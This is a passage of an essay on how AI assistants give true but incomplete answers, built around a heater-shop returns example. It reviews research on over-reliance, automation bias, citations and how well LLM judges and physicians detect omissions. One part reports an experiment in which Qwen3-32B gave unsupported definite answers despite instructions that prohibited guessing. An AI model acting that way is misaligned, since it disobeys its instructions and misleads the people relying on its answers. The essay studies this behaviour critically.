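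An organisation can change premise 3 by giving the assistant access to sales records. Late refunds to trade customers would probably be regular at only one of the two shops, so the assistant would no longer receive the same text at both. It could then pick up the kind of clue that Era by Eon planted in its simulated company.

The argument also does not show how often flat answers are wrong. If only 5 shops in 100 have an unwritten trade allowance, the answer "no" is correct at the other 95. Nobody seems to have measured how common such exceptions are.

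Bronder (2026) set up a similar situation as an experiment in *Why Didn't It Check?*. Each prompt contained a table with one value missing, and two hidden versions of the facts fitted the same prompt, so a definite answer could be right in one and wrong in the other. The model could look up the missing value with a single request, and its instructions prohibited guessing.

Qwen3-32B still gave an unsupported definite answer in 33 of 512 responses. Gemma 4 looked up the value every time. In a separate set of 64 cases, Qwen gave 21 such answers, 10 of them wrong and 11 right by luck. An organisation that checked only whether the answers were correct would have missed those 11.

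Bronder then returned to the 33 answers and supplied a missing value that contradicted them. Qwen withdrew all 33, but it withdrew none when the lookup returned no information. The tables were artificial and only one of the two models guessed, but the result fits the argument. Giving Qwen another turn to reconsider did not help unless it also received a new fact, and in the plumber's case a manager has to supply that fact.

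### Whether a conditional answer solves the problem

The assistant does not have to give a flat answer. It could reply, "Under the written policy, you are outside the 30-day period," which is true at both shops. The conclusion therefore applies only to flat answers.

But a true answer may still not help. The original reply to the plumber was of this kind, and he put the heater back in his van. Few customers would take the words "the policy" as a hint that managers do something else. For him to act differently, he has to learn from the answer that something outside the documents could matter and who would know about it.

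Like abstaining, this response leaves the plumber without a final answer. But unlike a plain "I don't know", it gives him the written rule, which is all that most customers need, and sends him to someone who can settle the rest.

Such an answer should contain four things:

| What to state | In the plumber's case |
|---|---|
| The source used | The returns policy on the shop's website |
| Its date | In force since 1 March 2026 |
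| What the assistant did not check | Whether managers make exceptions for trade accounts |
| Whom to ask | The trade desk, before taking the heater home |

The reply can still be short: "Our returns policy, in force since 1 March 2026, allows 30 days, so your heater is past the limit. I can't check whether managers make exceptions for trade accounts. If you have one, you could ask the trade desk before taking the heater home."

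The third item is the hardest to write. "There may be exceptions" is true of almost any rule, so it gives the reader no reason to act. Mentioning trade accounts is much more useful, and a model might generate that example because many businesses treat trade customers differently. The answer can raise the possibility without claiming that this shop has such an allowance. But a model is less likely to generate an exception that applies at only one branch.

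### Whether models give such answers

No one seems to have published a test of answers with all four parts. Related results suggest that models can write them but will not do so reliably from instructions alone. Gemma 4's reply about copper horse armour described what its passages covered and what information was still missing. But the gap was visible from the question, which named a material that the passages did not list.

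Asking a model for several things also makes it more likely to leave one out. In the EnterpriseRAG tests with irrelevant documents mixed in, the best model followed 83.8% of individual instructions, but only 26.8% of its answers followed every instruction. Models broke instructions about citing sources and handling gaps or conflicts among the most often. The shop could avoid some of these failures by having ordinary software add the source, its date and the right contact from labels stored with each document. The model would then only have to write the sentence about what it did not check.

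Even when models stay within their sources, they can drop words that limit a claim. In Mohammadi's test, "most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required English score was 6.5. The stronger judge found added or strengthened claims of this kind in 17% of the covered parts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19% for Llama, although both models were instructed to use only the text.

A second model may not notice what is missing either. Madiraju removed a necessary step from worked maths solutions and asked models whether the answer followed. The models approved 78% to 99% of the solutions. Many of these approvals were defensible because a reader could work out the missing step. Organisations should therefore tell a checker directly to look for omissions.

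### The cost of too many warnings

If every answer ends with advice to ask a colleague, staff lose much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. Suppose 40 customers ask a question each day and an unwritten exception affects two of them. A warning on every answer would send the other 38 to the staff for no reason. At five minutes each, they would take up more than three hours of staff time a day.

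Readers may also stop paying attention. *Safety Nudges* (2026) notes that people tend to ignore repeated security warnings, and recommends limiting redundant warnings and prioritising those with serious consequences.

The shop could therefore limit the warning to subjects where managers often make exceptions or where a wrong answer could hurt someone. If 8 of the 40 questions are about returns, and both affected customers are among those asking them, a warning on those 8 answers would still reach both customers and would cut unnecessary enquiries from 38 to 6.

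## What it means to rely too much on an answer

A warning about trade accounts helps the plumber only if he reads it and asks about them. Without a warning, he or a shop employee who uses the assistant to answer his question has to decide whether to accept the reply or look further.

The plumber who accepted the 30-day reply over-relied on it, because the reply needed supplementing. Under-reliance means rejecting an answer that was good enough. Appropriate reliance means telling good answers from bad ones and acting on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will usually be right, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) does not count this as appropriate reliance, because the person is just complying. The research it reviews usually defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which excludes cases like the plumber's,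 where the answer only needed supplementing.

Trust is the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is acting on its answers. An employee may read out the assistant's reply despite distrusting it, because a queue is forming, or may trust it and still call the trade desk because the order is large.

Trust and reliance are still connected. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose 30 artificial patients with AI advice and to rate their trust in the AI after each one. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Each group had only 20 doctors, but the pattern suggests that simply telling staff to trust the assistant less would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers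 and reject more correct ones.

### The usual measure and the cases it leaves out

In that study, each person first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer. The researchers set aside cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these do not show whether the advice had any influence. For the rest, they calculated

over-reliance = cases where the person switches to the AI's wrong answer ÷ cases where the AI is wrong and the person first disagreed

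under-reliance = cases where the person does not switch ÷ cases where the AI is right and the person first disagreed

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a stricter definition of over-reliance that counts only cases where wrong advice leads someone to abandon a correct first judgement. This separates the effect of the advice from other mistakes in reasoning, but it does not cover advice that is true but incomplete.

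The table gives five invented examples of the problem from the heater shop. In each, an employee forms a view, reads the assistant's reply and then deals with the customer. The "usual measure" column is based on a grader marking the replies against the shop's current written policies.

| Customer | Employee's first view | Assistant's reply | What the employee does | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
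| Heater failed after 18 months, under the new two-year warranty | Covered | The warranty lasts one year (false) | Refuses the claim | Over-reliance |
| Wants to use a 2023 H4 in a bathroom | Unsuitable | It is suitable (false) | Advises against it | Wrong advice resisted |
| Plumber with a 40-day-old heater | Too late | The policy allows 30 days (true) | Turns him away | Not counted |
| Another plumber with a 40-day-old heater | Trade customers may get longer | The policy allows 30 days (true) | Turns him away | Appropriate reliance |
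| Unopened heater, bought 40 days ago | Too late | The policy allows refunds within 30 days (true) | Sends her away without store credit | Not counted |

In two cases, the AI was wrong and the employee first disagreed with it. She switched to its answer in one of them, so over-reliance is 1 ÷ 2 = 50%. But four of the five customers left without something the shop would have given them. The second plumber's case is the most troubling. The employee half remembered the trade allowance but gave it up after reading a true sentence about the policy, and this counts as a success under the measure. If she had taken the heater back, that would have counted as under-reliance.

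To count such cases, a test could include answers that are correct as far as they go but lack one fact that would change what the person does. The researchers would make that fact available elsewhere, for example in another document or from a colleague, and calculate

missed-omission rate = incomplete answers the person acts on without finding the missing fact ÷ all incomplete answers

This formula does not require an initial disagreement, because an omission often gives the person nothing to disagree with. In the table, the rate is 3 ÷ 3 = 100%.

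The test should give the same cases to a group working without an assistant, because some people would miss the fact anyway. It should also include complete answers and record how often people look further when they don't need to. Otherwise, an employee who called the trade desk about every question would get a perfect score.

It also matters whether the person could have found the fact. The employee who had heard about longer returns for trade customers could have asked a manager. But an employee at another branch might have had no way to learn about the faulty thermostat on the Tuesday after the technician found it. Her customer would be just as badly served, but blaming her for over-reliance would hide the real problem, which is that nobody told her about the fault.

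### Acting on wrong advice and missing what nobody mentioned

Long before language models, researchers who studied aircraft and other automated systems named two kinds of mistake. A person makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice, and an omission error by failing to act because no advice came. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that imperfect decision aids lead to both. They also found that people handling several tasks at once pay less attention to the automated one, that this affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not correct it.

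A NASA-funded experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Automation*, Skitka describes how 80 students completed eight simulated flights with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge moving into a red zone. Some students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

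Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They relied on the aid this much even though they underestimated its reliability, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts reduced errors by 58.8%, but when the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no software.

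These are the clearest results on omissions, but they come from an easier situation than the plumber's. The students could have found every unannounced event by looking at the screen, but no display in the shop shows the 60-day allowance. The flight aid also gave no message about the events it missed, while the shop's assistant gives a fluent answer on the right subject. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people in conversation draw conclusions from what the other person does not say. A colleague who knew about the trade allowance would normally mention it, so an employee may conclude from the assistant's reply that no exception exists.

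Experiments with language models have mostly studied commission errors, in which people follow incorrect output. Ibrahim and colleagues write that researchers often describe over-reliance this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the finding that people overlook problems a system doesn't flag comes from research on automated systems that did not use AI.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

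Most assistants explain their answers, and many add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of explanations and links. In it, 308 US adults answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. For every question, they saw a prepared reply from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

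| Reply | Agreed when it was wrong | Agreed when it was right | Wanted to ask a follow-up question when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 28.2% |
| With links | 68.2% | 73.4% | 34.4% |
| With both | 76.9% | 79.9% | 12.7% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right answers by six. But when a reply had both an explanation and links, as a typical retrieval-based answer does, people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when it had neither.

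Contradictions helped people notice errors. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. A reply that leaves out the trade allowance is consistent, so an employee would not have this clue.

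The agreement rates do not measure over-reliance in the usual sense, because participants did not answer first on their own. The researchers had also picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so many people would have chosen the wrong answer without help. The differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

This experiment tested wrong answers, not omissions, but the last column of the table may still be relevant because a follow-up question is how an employee would learn that trade customers are treated differently. When a correct answer came with an explanation and links, the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 12.7%. Many of the questions that disappeared were probably requests for reasons or sources, which the fuller reply already contained. So the experiment can't show that people stopped wondering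 about exceptions, but a version with incomplete answers could test this.

### Who checks, and when

People check much more when the evidence is in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false and the AI's certainty as a percentage. The two documents behind the verdict were one click away on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

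In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas 189 of the 308 participants in the experiment with Theta never opened a link. Having the documents on the same screen may explain much of the difference, though this study's participants were also explicitly asked to judge the AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which similarly found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

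Explanations still made people less likely to open every document. Among those who received no explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations pointed to specific parts of the evidence.

The AI's errors in this study were wrong verdicts, so the study did not test omissions in the AI's answers. But one of the claims, that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, did contain an omission. A document showed that the claim came from a shortened quotation. The full quotation said this of badly placed windmills, and added that a windmill at a good site could repay the energy within three years. Participants could find the missing part because the researchers had put it on the screen. Warren and colleagues warn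 that selectively chosen evidence could be highly persuasive, and that people may find it harder to spot in longer documents.

People at work usually have to decide for themselves whether to check an AI answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could use any website or other AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two participants visited websites without AI answers for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

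Whether the chatbot's answer was right did not predict whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more checked ordinary websites less, and people checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Most seem to have checked or not checked out of habit, rather than in response to the particular answer. Being recorded may also have led some to check more than they would at home.

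This experiment, too, tested only wrong answers. But if people cannot direct their checks towards false answers, they will probably do no better with true but incomplete ones, which offer fewer clues. An organisation that leaves checking to individual judgement may end up with some employees who check everything and others who check nothing.

### Summaries that leave out one side

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these experiments to a test of omissions. In it, 2,004 US adults saw an imitation search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some pages also had an AI summary of those results that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

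Participants then rated their attitude on a six-point scale. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits were 0.38 points more favourable, and those who read about harms were 0.40 points less favourable. The harms summary also lowered people's stated intention to consume the product or support the practice by 0.35 points, but the benefits summary had no clear effect on intentions.

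These shifts are modest, but the side the summary left out was visible on the same page, and participants with a summary spent about as long on that page as those without one. The effect could plausibly be larger when a summary omits facts from a document the reader never sees.

The design has two weaknesses as a test of omissions. No group saw a balanced summary, so the shift in attitudes could come from repeating one side, leaving out the other, or both. There is also no correct attitude to sweeteners, so the experiment cannot show that anyone made a mistake. It would be much closer to the plumber's situation if participants made a decision that depended on one omitted fact instead of rating their attitudes.

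### What following a citation can reveal

Developers often present citations as the solution to over-reliance, and they have a good case. Links reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers, and most participants in the fact-checking study read the evidence when it was easy to open. Citations also show readers where the information came from, so an employee who notices that the reply cites only the website's returns policy might realise that trade terms could be somewhere else.

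But opening a link mainly lets the reader confirm what the answer states. Suppose the assistant's reply about the 30-day limit links to the returns policy, and all four of the original heater customers read it:

| Customer | Would the linked policy reveal the missing fact? |
|---|---|
| Owner of the unopened heater | Yes, the store credit is in the same passage |
| Owner of the heater that stopped working | No, the refund is in the warranty document |
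| Owner of the faulty thermostat | No, nobody has written about the fault |
| Plumber | No, managers have never written down the 60 days |

A reader who checks a citation can therefore find an omission if the missing fact is in the cited document and they read past the sentence that supports the answer. The cited page about double mastectomy, for example, included the point about prevention that the AI answer left out. Finding that the source supports the answer could even harm the other three heater customers by making them more confident in an answer that does not fit their case.

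The experiments give this argument some support, though none of them tested it directly. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, but they still got most of these questions wrong, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If people often miss a contradiction on a page they have opened, they may also miss an exception there.

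Searching independently is more promising than following the assistant's links, because it can turn up a document the assistant never retrieved. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues did this, and only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited were links from the chatbot. But visiting more of these pages was not associated with better answers. The researchers wrote questions for which many pages met some but not all of the conditions, so searchers could easily find the same misleading information as the chatbot.

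An organisation should keep citations, since they help people catch false statements, and should show the cited text beside the answer where it can. It should not treat an opened link as proof that someone has checked whether the answer is complete, which the plumber can do by calling the trade desk.

### When accepting an answer unchecked is reasonable

People who accept answers without checking them are not necessarily careless. In the experiment with Theta, those who opened a link spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who did not. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of statements in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. An employee who checked them all would gain little from using an assistant. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the time and effort it takes, the chance of finding a problem and the harm it would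 prevent.

Relying on an imperfect system can also produce better results overall. In Skitka's study, students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than students without it, but they responded correctly to more events overall, averaging 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. The aid's correct announcements more than made up for the errors it caused, though the average would be a poor measure of performance if each missed event meant a crash.

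When a shop uses an AI assistant, accepting its reply about opening hours without checking makes sense, because a mistake means one wasted trip for a customer. Doing the same with a reply about a heater that keeps switching off is much riskier, even if the assistant is equally reliable on both subjects, because the reply could leave out that the thermostat is dangerous.

A good average can also hide a group for whom the answer is nearly always incomplete. Suppose 95 of every 100 customers who ask about returns are ordinary shoppers and 5 have trade accounts. If the 30-day reply is complete for all the shoppers and none of the trade customers, the assistant gives a complete answer 95% of the time. An employee who knows nothing about the customer can reasonably rely on that figure, but it doesn't apply once the customer shows her a trade card, because the reply is incomplete for every trade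 customer.

People most often accept an assistant's answers because it has been right before. This is a sound reason if they learn about its mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason told their participants the correct answer after every problem, so trust could fall when the AI misled them. The shop's employee gets no such feedback, so each time she turns a plumber away, she assumes the assistant was right. After 200 similar cases, she may feel sure that it handles returns well, although she has never found out what happened to any of the trade customers.

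## Why missing information is hard for reviewers to find

A reviewer who checks the invented loyalty-card rule against the shop's returns policy will see that the policy contains no such rule. But the policy supports every word of the 30-day reply to the plumber, so she has to think of the missing fact before she can look for it.

Researchers have measured how much difference this makes, mostly by planting errors in texts and counting how many a reviewer catches. The difference is large for language models. There is less evidence on people, and it is more mixed.

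### Additions and deletions in simple texts

Models find omissions harder to detect than additions, even when they have the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy, and tested whether they could find the edits. According to a summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding inserted text, depending on the kind of document, and an average of 56.9% lower at finding deleted text.

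The benchmark paper attributes the difficulty to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each word to other words in the text. Deleted text leaves no words to relate to. When the researchers put a marker at each gap, the models regained much of their lost performance. A reviewer can't do this, because placing a marker requires already knowing where the omission is.

An omission can be hard to find even in a short list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models write and review answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. In one task, a model saw 15 words and had to list all those that fitted a rule, such as containing a double letter. Models were much better at judging one word at a time than at listing every word that qualified, and most of their errors were omissions.

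The researchers then planted errors in keys and asked models to review them. The models caught wrongly added words six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can see that "table" doesn't belong on a list of words with a double letter, but to notice that "letter" is missing, she has to go through all 15 words again, which amounts to writing the key herself.

The models probably caught some of the errors by luck, since they also flagged keys with no planted error. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues put detection at 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the result for omissions could be due to chance. On keys that listed synonyms, the models falsely reported missing words more often than they found real omissions.

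Most of these results come from models that had to answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, it listed the qualifying words almost as well as it judged them individually, probably because all 15 candidates were on the page and it could test each one in turn. A reviewer looking for omissions in longer texts needs a similar list of candidates, but usually nobody has written one.

### A test on clinical notes

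Clinical notes are the best-studied case. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. Companies check these drafts cheaply with LLM judges, which read the transcript and the note and flag problems. Fox and colleagues, whose company Composo runs such a judge, tested whether judges can detect what a note leaves out.

They built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had a note that contained all the important facts on a checked list, and a copy with one error. In 298 copies the error was a removed fact, and in the other 202 it was an added or altered one. The judge scored both notes, and the researchers calculated

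discrimination = share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of pairs where the scores tie

Discrimination is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The best of eight simple judge designs scored the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs and the same in 41%. Counting ties as half, its discrimination was about 0.43 + (0.41 ÷ 2), or 0.63.

All eight designs used the same model. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The table shows four of them.

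| What the judge did | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Checked whether the transcript supports the note, and answered yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Checked the same, and gave a score from 0 to 10 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Also checked whether anything important was missing, and gave a score | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Did this eight times and combined the scores | 0.939 | 0.634 |

Even these scores overstate how well the judges would do in real use, where a judge sees one note and has to decide whether to flag it without a complete copy to compare it with. The best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference small enough to be chance. A version that answered yes or no flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission but also 32.1% of complete ones, so its flags were weak evidence of an omission.

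### Telling the judge to look for omissions

Telling the judge to look for missing information helps a little. Composo's judge came with an instruction that omissions are not errors, and deleting that line did not improve detection. Replacing it with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the share of flawed notes the judge flagged to 25.6%, from 13.1% when the line was only deleted. Under every version of the instructions, the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

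A program that rewrote the judge's instructions and kept the best-scoring versions also produced no lasting gain. One rewritten version did better than the original on the notes used to select it, but slightly worse on new notes.

Letting the judge reason before answering helped more. On a smaller set of 151 pairs, it raised one design's discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. Detection of added and altered content also improved, so the gap between detecting those errors and detecting omissions did not close.

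A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did better. Prompted once to score both support and completeness, it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of complete notes. Its discrimination was still lower for omissions (0.683) than for added or altered content (0.961). Newer models may do better again, but a buyer should ask for separate results on omissions, because a combined score could hide this weakness.

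### Checking one fact at a time

Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with many narrow ones worked best. One of the test notes left out the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The best simple judge read the whole note three times without flagging the omission. A judge asked "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" has something specific to look for.

Fox and colleagues produced these narrow questions in four steps:

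1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per note. It never sees the note, so what the note leaves out cannot influence the list.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. Another check looks again at the facts marked absent.
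4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The researchers also tried using a single prompt to have one model list the transcript's facts and then look for each in the note. The model gave a score out of 10, and anything below 10 counted as a flag. This method worked only when the model had room to reason.

| | Four steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
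| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The four-step method flagged about as many flawed notes as Composo's judge did when the judge was instructed to report omissions, and it raised less than a quarter as many false alarms. The reviewer also knows what to look for when she uses the four-step method, whereas after a low score from the single prompt she has to compare the whole note with the transcript.

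The last step matters because an average would hide the missing fact. A note that lacks one of 38 facts still contains 97% of them. Across the 151 pairs, complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, which is too close to separate them reliably. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while flagging a low average caught 7.6%.

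A judge also loses much of the benefit of having the list if it gives only an overall score. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. It reached 0.786 with a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list.

The four-step method might succeed because the researchers built the test in the same way, by listing facts from transcripts. To try to rule this out, they had a physician judge ten notes on which the method and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict. The physician agreed with the four-step method every time. This is useful evidence, but there were only ten notes and the physician was one of the paper's authors.

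### What an unflagged note can tell a reviewer

Both methods still miss most omissions. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact and the rates in the table apply. The four-step method would flag 37 of the 150, along with 23 complete notes. Of the 940 unflagged notes, 113 (12%) would have an omission, compared with 15% of all notes before the check. The single prompt would lower this share to about 11%, but it would wrongly flag 53 complete notes. Flagged notes are therefore worth following up, but a reviewer who skips the unflagged ones will miss most of the omissions.

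The methods performed worst when a fact appeared twice in the original note and the researchers removed only the main mention. Of these 57 notes, the four-step method flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4. Not flagging them is partly defensible, since someone who reads the whole note can still find the fact. But the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, so a doctor who looks only in the expected place would miss it.

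Fact-by-fact checking is also poor at finding false statements, because a text can contain every fact on the list and still include invented ones. When the researchers scored notes by the share of listed facts present, the four-step method's discrimination on added or altered content was only 0.661. An organisation that uses this method needs a separate check for unsupported statements.

The rates also changed on notes from real products. The researchers ran both methods on 87 notes with a confirmed omission and 174 in which an earlier review had found no problem:

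| | Four steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Notes with no known problem flagged | 22.4% | 44.2% |

Real notes leave out more facts than the test notes, which had only one fact removed. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the earlier review missed or judged unimportant. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. An organisation would have to set the cut-off using its own material, because a figure from someone else's test may not apply.

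### Deciding what counts as missing

The real notes came from a companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations were recordings and written scenarios, so no real patients were involved. Claude Opus 5 proposed thousands of possible errors in the resulting 565 notes, and then it and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every one that seemed important. The study found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of notes.

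Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed findings, compared with between 54% and 86% of errors in earlier audits by people. The scribes may have differed, but reviewers' standards can also change the count greatly. On about a fifth of the notes, the researchers replaced the strict instruction to refute a finding wherever possible with a lenient one. The same model then confirmed 79.0% of the possible errors instead of 9.3%.

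Omissions are especially open to this kind of dispute. The reviewers confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can settle a suspected wrong dose by checking the transcript, but can nearly always argue that a missing fact did not need to be in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

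Written criteria make such judgements more consistent. In the judge study, two models rating how much each fact mattered agreed barely more than chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Two models that followed written criteria reached 0.66. The comparison is imperfect because the models and some of the facts also differed. Still, a shop that wants to count omissions should first decide which facts a reply about returns must contain, or two reviewers may report very different totals for the same replies.

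### How well people find omissions

People do not necessarily share the models' weakness. The most direct comparison is an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

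On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one dealt with all four. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error adequately, so 25% to 35% succeeded. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate. Despite the missed errors, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

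*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI-assisted clinical documentation. According to the review, omissions may be particularly difficult for people to identify too, because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. This explanation is plausible, but the review does not give separate detection rates for omissions and false statements.

The two views may be compatible. The physicians in the experiment had no source document beside the draft, so they had to rely on memory and medical knowledge to catch either kind of error. With a source, they might be able to check false statements much more easily, but to find an omission they would still have to think of the missing fact or read the whole source. The experiment also had only four flawed drafts, so one unusually easy or hard draft could have changed the comparison.

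Other studies suggest that people find more omissions when they have the source. Fox and colleagues cite one in which clinicians with the source document found 50.4% of omissions. In another, radiologists found an average of 61.8% of words missing from reports, but a missing word can make a sentence read oddly, which makes the omission easier to notice. We can reasonably expect people to miss many omissions, but without matching rates for false statements, we can't yet assume that they miss omissions more often than other errors.

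### Whether knowing the patient helps

In another study, physicians reported omissions far more often than fabrications. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to try a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes. The physicians commented on 147 summaries, and reviewers of the comments counted 46 mentions of missing information and 5 of fabricated or erroneous information.

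These counts don't show that omissions were easier to find, because nobody measured how many errors of each kind the summaries contained. If there were 200 omissions and 6 fabrications, for example, the physicians would have caught 23% of the omissions and 83% of the fabrications. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could read only a few notes at a time, so it probably left out more than a current system would.

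The physicians still noticed 46 gaps, perhaps partly because they knew the patients. A doctor who has referred someone for a kidney transplant will expect the summary to mention the referral. The tests used recent patient records, but Kahl and colleagues do not report whether the physicians had treated those patients.

The comments at least partly support another explanation. One physician complained that a summary left out the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which the physician said was mentioned in one of the summarised notes. That physician had evidently seen the source. Medical training could also have helped, since a doctor knows that a possible transplant belongs in a summary even without having met the patient.

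A study in which physicians did know the consultations gives the idea a little more support. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months and rated 356 of the resulting notes, which Fox and colleagues say were of the physicians' own consultations. The physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes. The census of three scribes, which compared each note with a full transcript, found omissions in 15.4%.

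The similar figures suggest that doctors who were in the room may notice about as many omissions as a strict comparison with the transcript would reveal. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because the products, patients and standards differed, and the physicians rated fewer than 5% of their notes. A better test would be to give the same flawed summary to the doctor who treated the patient and to a colleague who did not, and compare the omissions each finds.

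If familiarity does help, the shop's best reviewer for trade returns may be someone from the trade desk. A more careful person hired to compare replies with the policy could still miss the 60 days every time.

### When the documents lack the fact

The judges in the clinical tests had a transcript that contained every missing fact. The four-step method could therefore build its list from the transcript and find the gap by going through the list. A company assistant's reviewer has no such complete record. What she can find depends on where she gets her list:

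| Source of the list | Missing facts it would add |
|---|---|
| The passages the model received | Store credit for the unopened heater |
| Every document in the index | The refund for a heater that fails within a year |
| The technicians | The dangerous thermostat |
| The managers who handle trade accounts | The plumber's 60 days |

If the checklist is drawn from the passages or the whole index, a judge could check every fact on it correctly and still approve the plumber's reply, because the list would contain no question about trade customers. A more capable judge would not help. For facts like this, the checklist has to come from people or records outside the index.

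The shop's lists would also have to be more selective than a doctor's. A clinical note should record most of what matters in a consultation, but a good reply to a customer leaves out nearly all of the returns policy. In the clinical tests, one simple version of the method extracted about 62 facts per consultation without removing the unimportant ones, and it flagged 98.7% of complete notes as incomplete. A shop that checked each reply against every clause in its policies would probably flag nearly every complete reply too, so its list has to depend on the question and the customer.

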